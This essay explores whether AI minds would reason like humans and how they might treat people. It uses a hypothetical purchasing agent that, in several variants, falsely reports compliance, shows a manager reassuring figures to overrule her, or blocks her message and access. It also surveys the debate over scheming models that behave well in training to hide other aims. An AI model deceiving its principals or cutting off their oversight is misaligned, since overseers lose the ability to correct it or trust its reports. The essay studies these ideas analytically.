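# Would a machine reason as humans do, and would it treat humans as equals, tools or obstacles?

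## What exactly is being asked?

People tend to ask two questions about artificial minds together: whether a machine that can think would reason as humans do, and how it would regard humans once it was capable enough for its view of them to matter. The second question is much older than computers. Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) traces it back to Western thought about gods, angels and extraterrestrials, and applies it to machines far cleverer than any person, which might treasure, tolerate, ignore or eradicate us. The usual link between the two questions is the hope that a mind that thinks like us would also feel for us, or would at least see why it should leave us alone. To judge that hope, we need to know what "thinks like us" means, and what it would mean for a machine to treat someone as an equal, a tool or an obstacle.

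### A manager changes the task

Companies already hand parts of their supply chains to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. The Scottish distributor Peacock Salt has one designed to handle about 30,000 orders a year (Peachey, 2026, *Salt distributor deploys AI to automate 30,000 orders a year*). *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026) describes agents that spot a disruption, weigh the options and carry out a response within minutes, a process that used to take days, though people still check the critical decisions.

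In a hypothetical case, a more capable version of these systems runs purchasing, storage and delivery for a food wholesaler. Its task is to keep the shops supplied at the lowest possible cost. On a Friday, a manager tells it to buy vegetables from local growers starting Monday, even where they charge more. The agent correctly calculates that this will raise costs by eight percent. We can keep that calculation fixed and vary only how the manager counts in the agent's decisions.

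Suppose the agent treats her as an equal, whose interests and consent limit what it may do. It tells her about the eight percent and perhaps argues hard for the old arrangement. If she keeps to her decision, and the decision is hers to make, it switches suppliers on Monday. "Equal" here refers to standing, not ability. A surgeon may know better than the patient on every medical point and still need the patient's consent.

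If the agent treats her as a tool, it deals with her only for what it can get from her. Her signature releases large payments, so the agent keeps her content. It might buy a token crate from one local farm, report that the growers are taking part, and order everything else from the cheapest source. It might also do exactly as she asks, if that is the easiest way to keep the signatures coming.

An obstacle is a being whose actions or existence the agent has reason to prevent. If the agent sees her as an obstacle, her message goes missing, or her access to the ordering system lapses over the weekend.

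An agent could also treat her as a ward, a being it cares for but does not regard as an equal, as an owner cares for a pet. This agent expects higher costs to ruin her yearly review, so it overrules her for her own good. It sets the plan aside and shows her reassuring figures.

The agent may also be indifferent to her, which means that it gives her no weight in its decisions and harms or benefits her only by accident. For example, it sends forty trucks past her bedroom window at four in the morning because that road is shorter. If the shorter road ran elsewhere, she would sleep undisturbed. Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that "the AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", describing a much more powerful system that had another use for the atoms people are made of.

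None of this assumes that the agent has feelings. How an agent "regards" the manager means how facts about her affect its choices. The caution matters because people very readily attribute minds to machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of someone complaining that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about the hot chocolate.

### Where the borders run

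Philosophers made most of these distinctions long ago, for dealings among people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that using somebody is usually harmless, as when waiters and customers use each other to get tips and dinner. Immanuel Kant's rule forbids treating people *merely* as means, and the definition of a tool includes the word "only" for the same reason. An agent that needs the manager's signature but respects her refusal is not treating her as a tool.

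The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes tools from obstacles with the case of an usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child about to fall from a balcony. On one account, using people means intending their presence or participation to help. The usher doesn't intend this, and would have reached the child sooner had the balcony been empty. Philosophers who write on self-defense have names for the two patterns. *On Killing Threats as a Means* (2015) discusses Jonathan Quong's contrast between "opportunistic" agency, which uses people to survive, and "eliminative" agency, which gets rid of them. The difference matters a great deal to the person concerned, because someone who uses you has a reason to keep you around for as long as you are useful.

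A plan can also harm people who have no part in it. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose definitions appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, distinguished harm that comes from deliberately involving people in a plan from harm that is a side effect of it. A terror bomber needs civilians to suffer, while a tactical bomber aims at a munitions plant and harms the civilians nearby as a side effect. The trucks under the manager's window are like the tactical bombing, since disturbing her sleep is not part of the plan. Side effects alone do not prove indifference, though. An agent that cared about her sleep might still take the short road in an emergency and make as little noise as it could.

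The border between peer and ward is the easiest to miss, because a ward may be treated with great kindness. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) contrasted the attitude of a participant in a relationship with the "objective attitude", which sees a person as something to manage, handle, cure or train. The objective attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but it excludes resentment, gratitude and real argument. Strawson wrote of such a person that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". The agent with the cheerful figures has stopped arguing with the manager and started handling her. Strawson added that people can temporarily take this view of normal adults too, as a relief from the strains of involvement or as an aid to policy. So there is no reason to expect a machine to hold one attitude toward everybody, or to keep the same attitude toward one person.

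We can sort the five cases by whether the manager's welfare matters to the agent for its own sake, and whether her say does. Both matter if the agent treats her as a peer, and only her welfare matters if it treats her as a ward. If neither matters, the agent will treat her differently as circumstances change, even though its values stay the same. She will be a tool on Thursday, when it needs a signature, an obstacle on Friday, when her message arrives, and irrelevant on Saturday.

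It also follows that the vegetables delivered on Monday are weak evidence of how the agent regards the manager. It may have done what she asked because it respects her or because it wants her to keep signing.

### Standard, process and values

The arithmetic was right in all five versions. This suggests that "thinks like us" combines three things that can vary separately: the standard of correct reasoning, the process of reaching conclusions, and the values the reasoning serves.

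The standard concerns whether a conclusion follows from its premises. In a valid inference, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true, whether a person or a machine draws it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives an example: Ann is either at the museum or at the concert, and she is not at the museum, so she is at the concert. Someone who accepts both premises but keeps looking for her in the museum has made a mistake, however natural it may be. Kant held that logic teaches how the understanding ought to proceed, not how it does proceed.

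The process is what happens in a head or a machine. Harman (1984) argued in *Logic and Reasoning* that reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, and that no rule of logic is such a procedure. Suppose the wholesaler's agent believes that every supplier on its list delivers within two days, and that a firm that ships by sea from Peru is on the list. It follows that the Peruvian firm delivers within two days. A sensible reasoner will reject that conclusion and give up one of the premises, but the rule of inference does not determine which. Harman also noted that minds are finite, so a reasoner should not fill its memory with every trivial consequence of its beliefs. Different reasoners can therefore be held to the same standard and work in quite different ways. For example, a child adding 48 and 37 carries a one, while a pocket calculator switches circuits in binary, and both get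 85.

Values are the ends that reasoning serves. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which leaves open what the ends are. People disagree about whether great intelligence would bring particular ends with it. On one side is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal.

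A reasoner can resemble humans in both standard and process and still treat a person as a tool, as Kant's example of a false promise shows. A man needs money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never can, because nobody will lend it to him otherwise. He has an ordinary human brain, and each step of his thinking is sound. Yet in Kant's view the lender cannot possibly agree to what the man is doing, because the plan works only if the lender doesn't know about it.

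A visitor from another planet might not think in words or feel guilt, and might weigh thousands of considerations at once in a way no human can follow, yet always return the grain it borrows on the day it promised. Bostrom explains how an agent might come to be like this. Others will not deal with an agent they cannot trust, so it may have reason to adopt keeping its commitments as a goal in itself and to let others verify that it has done so. A farmer would be safer lending to this visitor than to Kant's borrower. But keeping promises is only part of treating someone as an equal. The visitor may care about its promises and not at all about farmers, in which case it could still do anything to them that it has not promised not to do.

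Anyone who hopes that a machine with a humanlike mind would be kind to humans therefore needs an argument connecting how the machine reasons to what it values. Evidence that it makes human errors, or reaches its answers in human ways, is not enough by itself.

### How developers make an AI agent

Developers don't write a present-day AI agent's attitude to managers line by line. The agent's core is usually a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of development. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an immense amount of material, which for a language model is mostly human writing. This takes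 weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model has broad information, including a great deal about people, but it is not yet an assistant. Given an exam question, it might well continue with the next exam question instead of answering.

Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant or agent. It includes further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that scores well more likely. The score may reflect what human judges prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code works or a sum is correct. Training with an automatic check reinforces whatever passes, even if human judges would disapprove, and the exercise may involve no people at all.

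Many models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately answered "sugar cube". A model that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues, and chose the coffee bean. The written steps look like a person thinking aloud, but the computation that produced them could still be very unlike human thought.

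Developers turn such a model into an agent by using software called scaffolding to connect it to tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a company's ordering system. A user gives the agent a goal, often in ordinary language, and it plans, acts, looks at the result and acts again. The way the wholesaler's agent treats the manager could therefore come from the writing it was trained on, the scores it received or the wording of its instructions, and an observer who sees only its conduct will struggle to tell which.

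### What the agent wants for its own sake

Much depends on whether the manager is changing a final goal or an instrumental one. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom observes that an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns more. But an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is less likely to bring about what it wants now if it later stops wanting it.

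How the agent responds to the Friday message depends on why it pursues low cost. If low cost is only a means of giving the company what its people want, the message is useful news, like a report that a port has closed, and the agent replans. But if low cost is its final goal, the manager is about to replace the standard by which it judges its plans, and she becomes an obstacle. This can happen even if the agent doesn't dislike her and its reasoning is flawless.

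Bostrom's argument is about agents that have final goals, and it allows exceptions, such as an agent that wants its goals to fit other people's preferences. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, stresses that the underlying supposition is only that a superintelligent AI *could* be programmed with stable, overwhelming final goals. It is far from obvious whether a language model with a task in its instructions has such goals, since the task arrived as text and further text may be enough to replace it.

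### Attitude and power

How an agent sees people matters more when they cannot stop it. A cat may see its owner as a tool for getting food, but this does little harm because the owner can stop the cat.

Attitudes matter to people in their own right. Strawson remarked that having one's hand stepped on may hurt as much when it is an accident as when it is done in contempt, yet only the contempt provokes a certain kind of resentment. How much damage an attitude does depends on the means available. If the wholesaler's agent regards the manager as an obstacle, but she can revoke its access, call the suppliers herself and restore last week's orders from a backup, the company loses a weekend. If the agent holds every supplier account and nobody at the firm remembers how to run the warehouse by hand, it gets its way with the same attitude.

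Power also affects how much we can learn from an agent's good behavior. While the manager can switch the agent off, it has reason to behave well even if it gives her interests no weight. Once she can't, that reason is gone, and how the agent treats her depends on its regard for her. *What might superintelligences value?* similarly argues that in a world that superintelligences dominate, humanity's fate depends on their attitude to us.

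A humanlike attitude might not be good enough in that position. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* describes people as "far from reliably human-friendly" and concludes that superintelligent machines would have to do a lot better than we do. Kant's borrower could cheat only one lender at a time, and lenders talk to each other, but a superintelligent machine might not face those limits.

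## What follows from the number of possible minds?

People who doubt that a machine would think like us often argue that there are so many ways to build a mind that building a human-like one would take luck. The argument depends on the idea of a space of possible minds, the set of all designs for a thinking system, with human minds as one small part of it.

### Mapping minds

The phrase "space of possible minds" comes from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, proposed mapping the differences among many kinds of system instead of looking for a single line between things with minds and things without. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, says Sloman wanted this work done at two levels, by surveying what different minds can do and by working out which software-like designs would explain those abilities. For example,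 we might observe that a dog and a delivery robot both find their way home, and then ask whether they use the same kind of internal map. Sloman also expected sharp breaks in the space rather than a gradual progression from stones to people.

Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, has developed the idea over several years. *The Space of Possible Minds* (Shanahan, 2018) covers animals, extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI we might build. Shanahan points out that traits found together in people may occur separately in other minds. We can imagine a machine that is aware of its surroundings but feels no emotion and cannot suffer. The food wholesaler's agent could plan as well as any human and still lack whatever makes a human planner sorry to wake someone at four in the morning.

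In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) also draws the space of possible minds as a chart with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick sits in the corner where both are lowest. Shanahan treats the octopus as only moderately exotic, because a diver can swim up to one, look it in the eye and put new objects within its reach. A featureless alien cube would be much harder to get to know, because scientists would first have to decode the activity inside it and find a way to interact with whatever was there. In Shanahan's view, the vocabulary of consciousness would not apply to something that behaved in complex ways nobody could ever make sense of. Such a being might seem to belong in an empty part of the chart, which he calls the "void of inscrutability".

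Shanahan's chart in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) puts simple chatbots at the edge of this void. Their use of language is very human-like, but they are otherwise more exotic than a bee or a cat. A computer could stop a chatbot halfway through a sentence, run something else for a year and then resume, and the sentence would come out the same. The brain of a child catching a ball cannot pause like that. Shanahan admits that the chart is purely rhetorical and would not survive close philosophical scrutiny. It still illustrates a difficulty in counting human-like minds, because how close a chatbot is to us depends on whether we measure its conversation or how it works.

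### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky set out the argument from numbers in 2008, in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. He begins with what living things have in common. Evolution tends to preserve a part once many other parts depend on it. ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine, has stayed essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria for two billion years. Humans have much more in common with one another. A species that reproduces sexually can't vary too much, and all humans share one brain architecture, so a question about what humans do often has a sensible answer.

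The term "AI" covers designs that could have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia. Yudkowsky compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Nobody could say what non-ducks eat, because the word would cover horses, bicycles and the Moon. On his map of possible minds, all humans fit into a tiny dot. The dot sits inside a region of cleverer minds that we would still recognize as people, and that region sits inside another, made up of what those minds might grow into. The rest of the map contains even stranger designs.

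A trillion bits would fit on an ordinary phone. Each bit is a zero or a one, so a trillion bits or fewer could specify about two to the trillionth power different minds, a number with some 300 billion digits. The claim that every one of these minds would want to protect itself has that many chances to be false, since a single exception refutes it. It is therefore far riskier than the claim that at least one would, which a single example makes true. Yudkowsky thinks people make claims about every AI because they imagine themselves in the machine's place and report what they would do.

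The warning applies to pessimists as well, because "all AIs will be hostile" is as vulnerable to a counterexample as "all AIs will be kind". It has less force against claims that can be proved. For example, every mind on the list fits into a trillion bits, because we defined the list that way. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a restatement of the argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, also allows reasoning about what *most* designs are like. Even if most of them have a property we dislike, in that account, we may still be able to find one that lacks it.

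### Arguments that don't persuade

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, there is a possible mind that doesn't accept it, because a mind is a physical system and agreeing is a physical event inside it. Suppose a transistor puts out +3 volts when a machine agrees with something. We could build a nearly identical machine whose transistor puts out −3 volts at that moment, however good the argument is. Yudkowsky concludes that whether an argument compels agreement depends on the mind considering it. He is replying to people who hope that any sufficiently advanced machine would discover the right moral principle for itself, whoever built it.

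Two minds can also disagree without any sabotage. In another of his examples, a reasoner draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reds and two to the number of draws, puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. A second reasoner may obey the laws of probability just as strictly and arrive at 2/7 if, for instance, it is certain that the barrel started with six balls of each color and that nobody puts any back. Seven balls would then remain, two of them red. The reasoners differ only in what they believed about the barrel beforehand.

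So even if the manager has an excellent case for buying from local growers, the agent may understand every step and remain unmoved. How likely this is depends on the agent. The gray man example shows that someone could build a machine that resists a given argument, but developers have no obvious reason to do so.

### Minds as numbers

Yampolskiy tried to prove some general facts about the space of possible minds by treating every mind as software. If materialism is true, he reasons, an accurate simulation of a brain would be a mind too. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which we can read as a whole number, so minds are countable, meaning that we could in principle put them in a numbered list. The list is infinite because any mind whose favorite number is N could be copied and its favorite number changed to N + 1, and this could be repeated forever. There is a smallest mind but no largest,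 although physics limits what anyone could run.

A simple procedure would eventually produce every mind on the list: go through the whole numbers and keep those that encode a mind. Recognizing those numbers is the hard part, because Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out a general method for deciding such questions about programs. Yampolskiy therefore suggests stopping each check after a fixed time. He also argues that humans could never fully understand some minds, because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and other minds have many more. This sets a very high bar for understanding, since people understand how an odometer works without having a separate thought for each reading.

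The favorite-number proof shows how little we learn from counting possible minds. The minds it generates are all different, but they could all treat the manager in the same way. We could also start the series with a simulated human and get infinitely many human-like minds. With infinitely many minds that are human-like and infinitely many that are not, the human-like fraction has no definite value until somebody decides how much weight each design gets. *Artificial Fun* (2016) nevertheless infers that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours, because a human mind can perform only a limited number of algorithms. Even if some weighting made this true, it wouldn't follow that the next machine built will be more intelligent than we are.

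### From counts to chances

The kind of mind developers get depends on how they search the possible designs. Suppose there are a billion designs, and a thousand of them are human-like in some respect that matters to us. If developers picked one at random, their chance of getting a human-like design would be one in a million. With a training method that produced a human-like design nine times in ten, they would probably get one, even though the number of possible designs hadn't changed.

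To do this, the method has to favor the average human-like design about nine million times as strongly as the average other design. We can calculate from the count how selective a method needs to be, but we have to study the method to find out how selective it is. Training on human writing is an obvious candidate, though it might select for human phrasing much more strongly than for human concern for others.

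Natural selection is regularly strong enough to produce outcomes that are rare among the possible ones. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an online essay, asks readers to think of all the DNA that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of it would produce legs, and most would produce blobs of brain. Someone who knew only this would expect intelligent animals not to have legs. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likens arguments from the number of possible AIs to those of creationists, who count the possible proteins, note that almost none would work, and conclude that nothing could have found the working ones by chance. Evolution doesn't search by chance alone, since it keeps what works. The comparison of their logic is fair, but we know that evolution favors proteins that work, and we know much less about what AI training favors.

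Imagining a mind picked at random raises a further problem, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* explains with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about geometry. A triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. The puzzle is how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3.
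- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole area of the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method is random, and the question has no answer until we choose one. "A random mind" is just as unclear, because it could mean a random goal, a random program or random connection strengths in a neural network. The share of human-like minds could be different for each.

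### The dispute over scheming

The most heated debate about counting concerns schemers, AI systems that behave well in training to hide other aims. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith laid out the case for expecting them. A model that scores well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well in training. In this sense there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responded by applying the same reasoning to addition.

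Their example is a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways give wrong answers to new problems. Reasoning from this count, one would expect the network to memorize its examples and fail at everything else, but such networks do learn to add. Larger networks can represent even more wrong answers, yet they usually do better on new problems.

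Training can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53 percent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training passed close to these networks but produced one that scored 98.5 percent on new examples.

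Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which says to give all outcomes the same probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. Used carelessly, it gives every event a 50 percent chance, since the event either happens or doesn't. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

Critics replied in the discussion of the essay that the addition example counts the wrong things. Many different settings of a network's connections produce the same behavior, and simpler behavior leaves more room for variation. In a program with 1,000 bits of memory, if a rule for addition takes up 200 bits, the other 800 can contain anything, so there are two to the 800th power versions of the same adder. If memorizing the examples takes up 700 bits, only 300 are left, so there are at most two to the 300th power memorizers,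 even if each fails in a different way. By this count, adders vastly outnumber memorizers, which correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

This saves the counting argument by turning it into a claim that training favors simplicity, but the critics then need to show that simplicity favors bad goals. One of them argued that the simplest possible goal would be an absurd one, such as maximizing blackness. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the argument more carefully. Human values are full of special cases and fine distinctions, so training might settle on a simpler pattern in the data, even if the intended behavior would fit the data best.

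An experiment from the same discussion gives some support to both sides. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the coin was somewhere else in just a couple of percent of the training levels, the agent learned to go for the coin. Countless strange goals would still have fitted the new levels, and the agent didn't learn any of them. But the agent was much too simple to scheme, so the result is only weak evidence about a system that could work out what its trainers wanted and pretend.

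Carlsmith himself puts more weight on a looser argument, that there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope reject this too, but defeating a counting argument only removes a reason to expect schemers. To justify a figure as low as 0.1 percent, they also need evidence that schemers are unlikely. They offer some, though only in outline. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle cue.

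The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. In the discussion of *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a defender of counting used made-up numbers to illustrate the argument. A random neural network with superhuman intelligence might have one chance in 10<sup>9999</sup> of being friendly. Pretraining might raise that to about 20 percent, and post-training to perhaps 50 percent. Even on this view, whether the network is friendly depends almost entirely on its training. The essay's author agreed that counts are some evidence, but said they should carry less weight the further they are from how developers actually train these systems.

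We therefore can't assume a machine will resemble us just because it is intelligent, but the huge number of alien designs doesn't make a resemblance unlikely either. If the wholesaler tells the manager only that the company has bought "an AI", she has learned almost nothing about how it will treat her. She would learn more by asking how its developers trained it, and on what.

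## Must every capable reasoner follow the same logic?

Logic might be one thing that training cannot change. It is hard to see how a different upbringing could make it right to keep looking for Ann in the museum after ruling that out. The German logician Gottlob Frege tested this idea in the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893) by imagining beings whose laws of thought contradict ours and often lead them to opposite conclusions in practice.

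Frege was arguing against philosophers who took logic to describe how humans think. If beings reasoned differently from us, these philosophers could say only that the beings have their laws and we have ours, much as cows can live on grass and we can't. Frege wanted to know who was right. He held that the laws of logic concern what is true, whoever believes it, and he called the beings' condition an "unknown kind of madness". Scholars still disagree about whether he meant that such beings would think badly or that they would not be thinking at all. If they would think badly, someone could perhaps build a machine whose mind had the same serious fault, but if they would not be thinking, every machine that thinks must share our basic logic.

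### The wood sellers

Ludwig Wittgenstein was slower to call anyone mad. His *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, published posthumously in 1956, describes people who sell wood by the area it covers, however high the pile. Suppose they charge $10 per square meter. A pile three meters high that covers two square meters costs $20. If we spread the same logs one meter deep, they cover six square meters and cost $60. Wittgenstein imagines showing this to the sellers, who might reply that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. We would probably conclude that they don't mean what we mean by "a lot of wood" and have a different system of payment.

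The philosopher Barry Stroud read the story of the wood sellers as supporting a position between two others, as Riegelnik explains in *Understanding Wittgenstein's Wood Sellers*. One is Frege's view that the sellers must be insane. The other is that our ways of counting and inferring are conventions we could replace. Stroud pointed out that the sellers seem easy to understand only until we fill in the details. For example, a man could pick up all the wood he can carry, drop it so that it scatters, and find that, by the sellers' reckoning, he had been carrying more than he can carry. If "more wood" is just their phrase for "wood over a larger area", they may reason exactly as we do. Otherwise, we no longer know what they believe.

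### Could we recognize an illogical mind?

Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) built a general argument on this kind of difficulty. Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "handsome yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the mast's position, but if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently.

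With a complete stranger, we have to do this for every word. We may know at the start which sentences the stranger accepts, but their accepting a sentence depends on both what it means and what they believe, and we know neither. Davidson argued that we can begin only by assuming that the stranger is right about most things and matching their sentences to what we can see is true. In his words, "Charity is forced on us". People can still disagree, but only if they agree about much else. Two people can quarrel about whether a ketch is seaworthy because they agree that it is a boat and that boats ought to float.

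In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson has the interpreter begin this procedure by reading her own basic logic into the stranger's sentences. If a machine seemed to say repeatedly that the truck had arrived and had not arrived, we should suspect our translation of "not" before concluding that the machine believed a contradiction. If a being's beliefs came out mostly false or incoherent on every translation, we would have no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

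An obvious objection is that a mind could have thoughts even if we failed to interpret it. Davidson saw that he could not simply define language as whatever we can translate. He argued instead that we cannot understand what it would mean for an alien language to be largely true apart from translating it into our own. Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not translate much of what adults say about physics, but they would be wrong to infer that adults were saying nothing. We could be in the same position with some other mind.

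Nagel's objection is hard to answer if the question is which minds are possible. Davidson's conclusion was partly about what we could ever judge, and he denied having shown that all speakers share one conceptual scheme. We can also have evidence of thought without being able to translate it. If a machine ran a busy port for years without losing a ship, we would have good reason to believe that something inside it kept track of ships, even if we couldn't translate any of its internal signals. Its success would also suggest that it was mostly right about the port. So Davidson's requirement of true belief has some force for capable machines, though that force comes from what they manage to do and is limited to the matters they handle.

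### Following a rule

A reasoner could accept every law of logic and still fail to reason. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in 1895, is a short comic dialogue about a step in Euclid's geometry. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

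The Tortoise accepts A and B but declines to conclude (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C as soon as Achilles has written it down, but still doesn't accept Z. Achilles adds (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and the Tortoise accepts that too. Achilles warns that "Logic would take you by the throat", and the Tortoise tells him to write that in the notebook as well. Some months later they have reached a thousand and one steps.

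Achilles gets stuck because he keeps turning the rule into another premise. Extra premises give the Tortoise more to reason from, but at some point it has to draw a conclusion. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, took this to show that learning to infer "is learning to do something". The same is true of software. A file can contain the sentence "if there are fewer than forty crates of leeks, order more", along with a thousand sentences about when to apply it, but nothing will be ordered until a program acts on one of them.

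Logic can't force the Tortoise or Yudkowsky's −3 volt machine to agree. But a creature that never drew a conclusion couldn't feed itself or run a warehouse, so a capable agent has to follow some rules of inference, even if it can't state them. Its conduct is better evidence of which rules it follows than any principles it states.

### Rival logics

Logicians disagree about some of the rules. Classical logic, the kind in most textbooks, includes the law of excluded middle, the rule that for any statement, either it or its negation is true. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, don't accept this as a general law. They think that to assert "A or B" in mathematics, we need a proof of A or of B, or at least a method that would produce one.

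A famous short proof shows what is at stake. An irrational number is one that we can't write as a fraction of whole numbers, such as √2. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power give a rational result? Consider √2 raised to the power √2. If the result is rational, we have our example. If it is irrational, we can raise it to the power √2 again, which gives √2 squared, or 2. Either way, an example exists. The intuitionist objects that the proof hasn't produced one, since it leaves open which of the two cases holds. (A much harder theorem from 1934 shows that it is the latter.)

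Another dispute is about what follows from a contradiction. Suppose the wholesaler's records list a crate as both sold and not sold. An "or" statement needs only one true half, so if the crate is sold, it is true that the crate is sold or the Moon is made of cheese. But the crate is also not sold, so the Moon must be made of cheese. In classical logic, any contradiction can be used to prove anything in this way. Supporters of paraconsistent logics, which block this result, usually reject the last step. It is the same step used in the example of Ann, the museum and the concert, and they consider it safe only where there are no contradictions. This matters in practice because large databases often contain conflicting entries, which shouldn't be used to prove unrelated claims.

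Despite these disputes, the rival logics have a great deal in common. Every step an intuitionist accepts in ordinary arithmetic is also classically valid. In 1933, Kurt Gödel showed how to translate the theorems of classical arithmetic into forms that intuitionists can prove, so a contradiction in either system would produce one in the other. Two machines that used these logics could therefore exchange results, as long as each knew which rules the other was using, and neither would resemble Frege's mad beings.

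### The price of incoherence

The rules so far have concerned what follows for certain, but a purchasing agent deals mostly in probabilities. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s gave early versions of a well-known argument that these must also be consistent with one another.

Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if the dockworkers strike on Monday and another pays a dollar if they don't. An agent that gives each outcome a 60 percent chance regards 60 cents as a fair price for each ticket. If it buys both, it spends $1.20 and collects $1, so it loses 20 cents whatever the dockworkers do. If an agent thinks 40 cents is fair for each ticket, someone can buy both from it for 80 cents and collect the dollar. An agent avoids a sure loss only if its two prices add up to exactly a dollar. Similar bets justify the other basic laws of probability, and no finite set of such bets can guarantee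 a loss for an agent whose prices obey them all.

An agent could protect itself in other ways, such as refusing to bet, or noticing that it already owns the strike ticket and offering only 40 cents for the other one. Ramsey's deeper point still holds. The two tickets together are worth exactly a dollar, so an agent that prices them at $1.20 separately is valuing the same thing in two ways. The wood sellers have a similar problem. A trader could buy a tall pile from them for $20, spread it out and, if they buy at the same rates, sell it back for $60.

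Competition would therefore tend to push capable agents toward coherence, at least where others can profit from their mistakes. But coherent agents can still differ in their probabilities and values. Of the two reasoners with the barrel of red and white balls, one puts the chance of red at 5/7 and the other at 2/7, yet both are safe from a sure loss because each gives the remaining probability to white. An agent with perfectly coherent probabilities could also put no value on the manager's sleep, unless some philosophers are right that being rational requires being moral.

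### Why finite minds take shortcuts

No finite agent could be fully coherent anyway, because the laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of one. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1990, a perfectly coherent agent would have paid a full dollar for a ticket that paid one dollar if the theorem followed from the usual axioms of mathematics. A sensible person would have paid less, because nobody had a proof yet.

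In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered what it would take to check a set of beliefs for consistency by going through every combination of true and false. Two beliefs give four combinations, ten give 1,024, and 138 give about 3.5 × 10<sup>41</sup>. He imagined a computer that checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even in 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe, it couldn't finish checking 138 independent beliefs, far fewer than a person has.

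Cherniak concluded that an agent needs to make only some of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants. There would be no point in describing an agent that made none as having beliefs, but if we required all of them, nobody would qualify. In one of his examples, a man who doesn't want to die holds a match near a gas tank to see whether the tank is empty, even though he knows that the match is lit and that a flame can ignite gasoline. He has a mind, but he didn't connect these beliefs in time.

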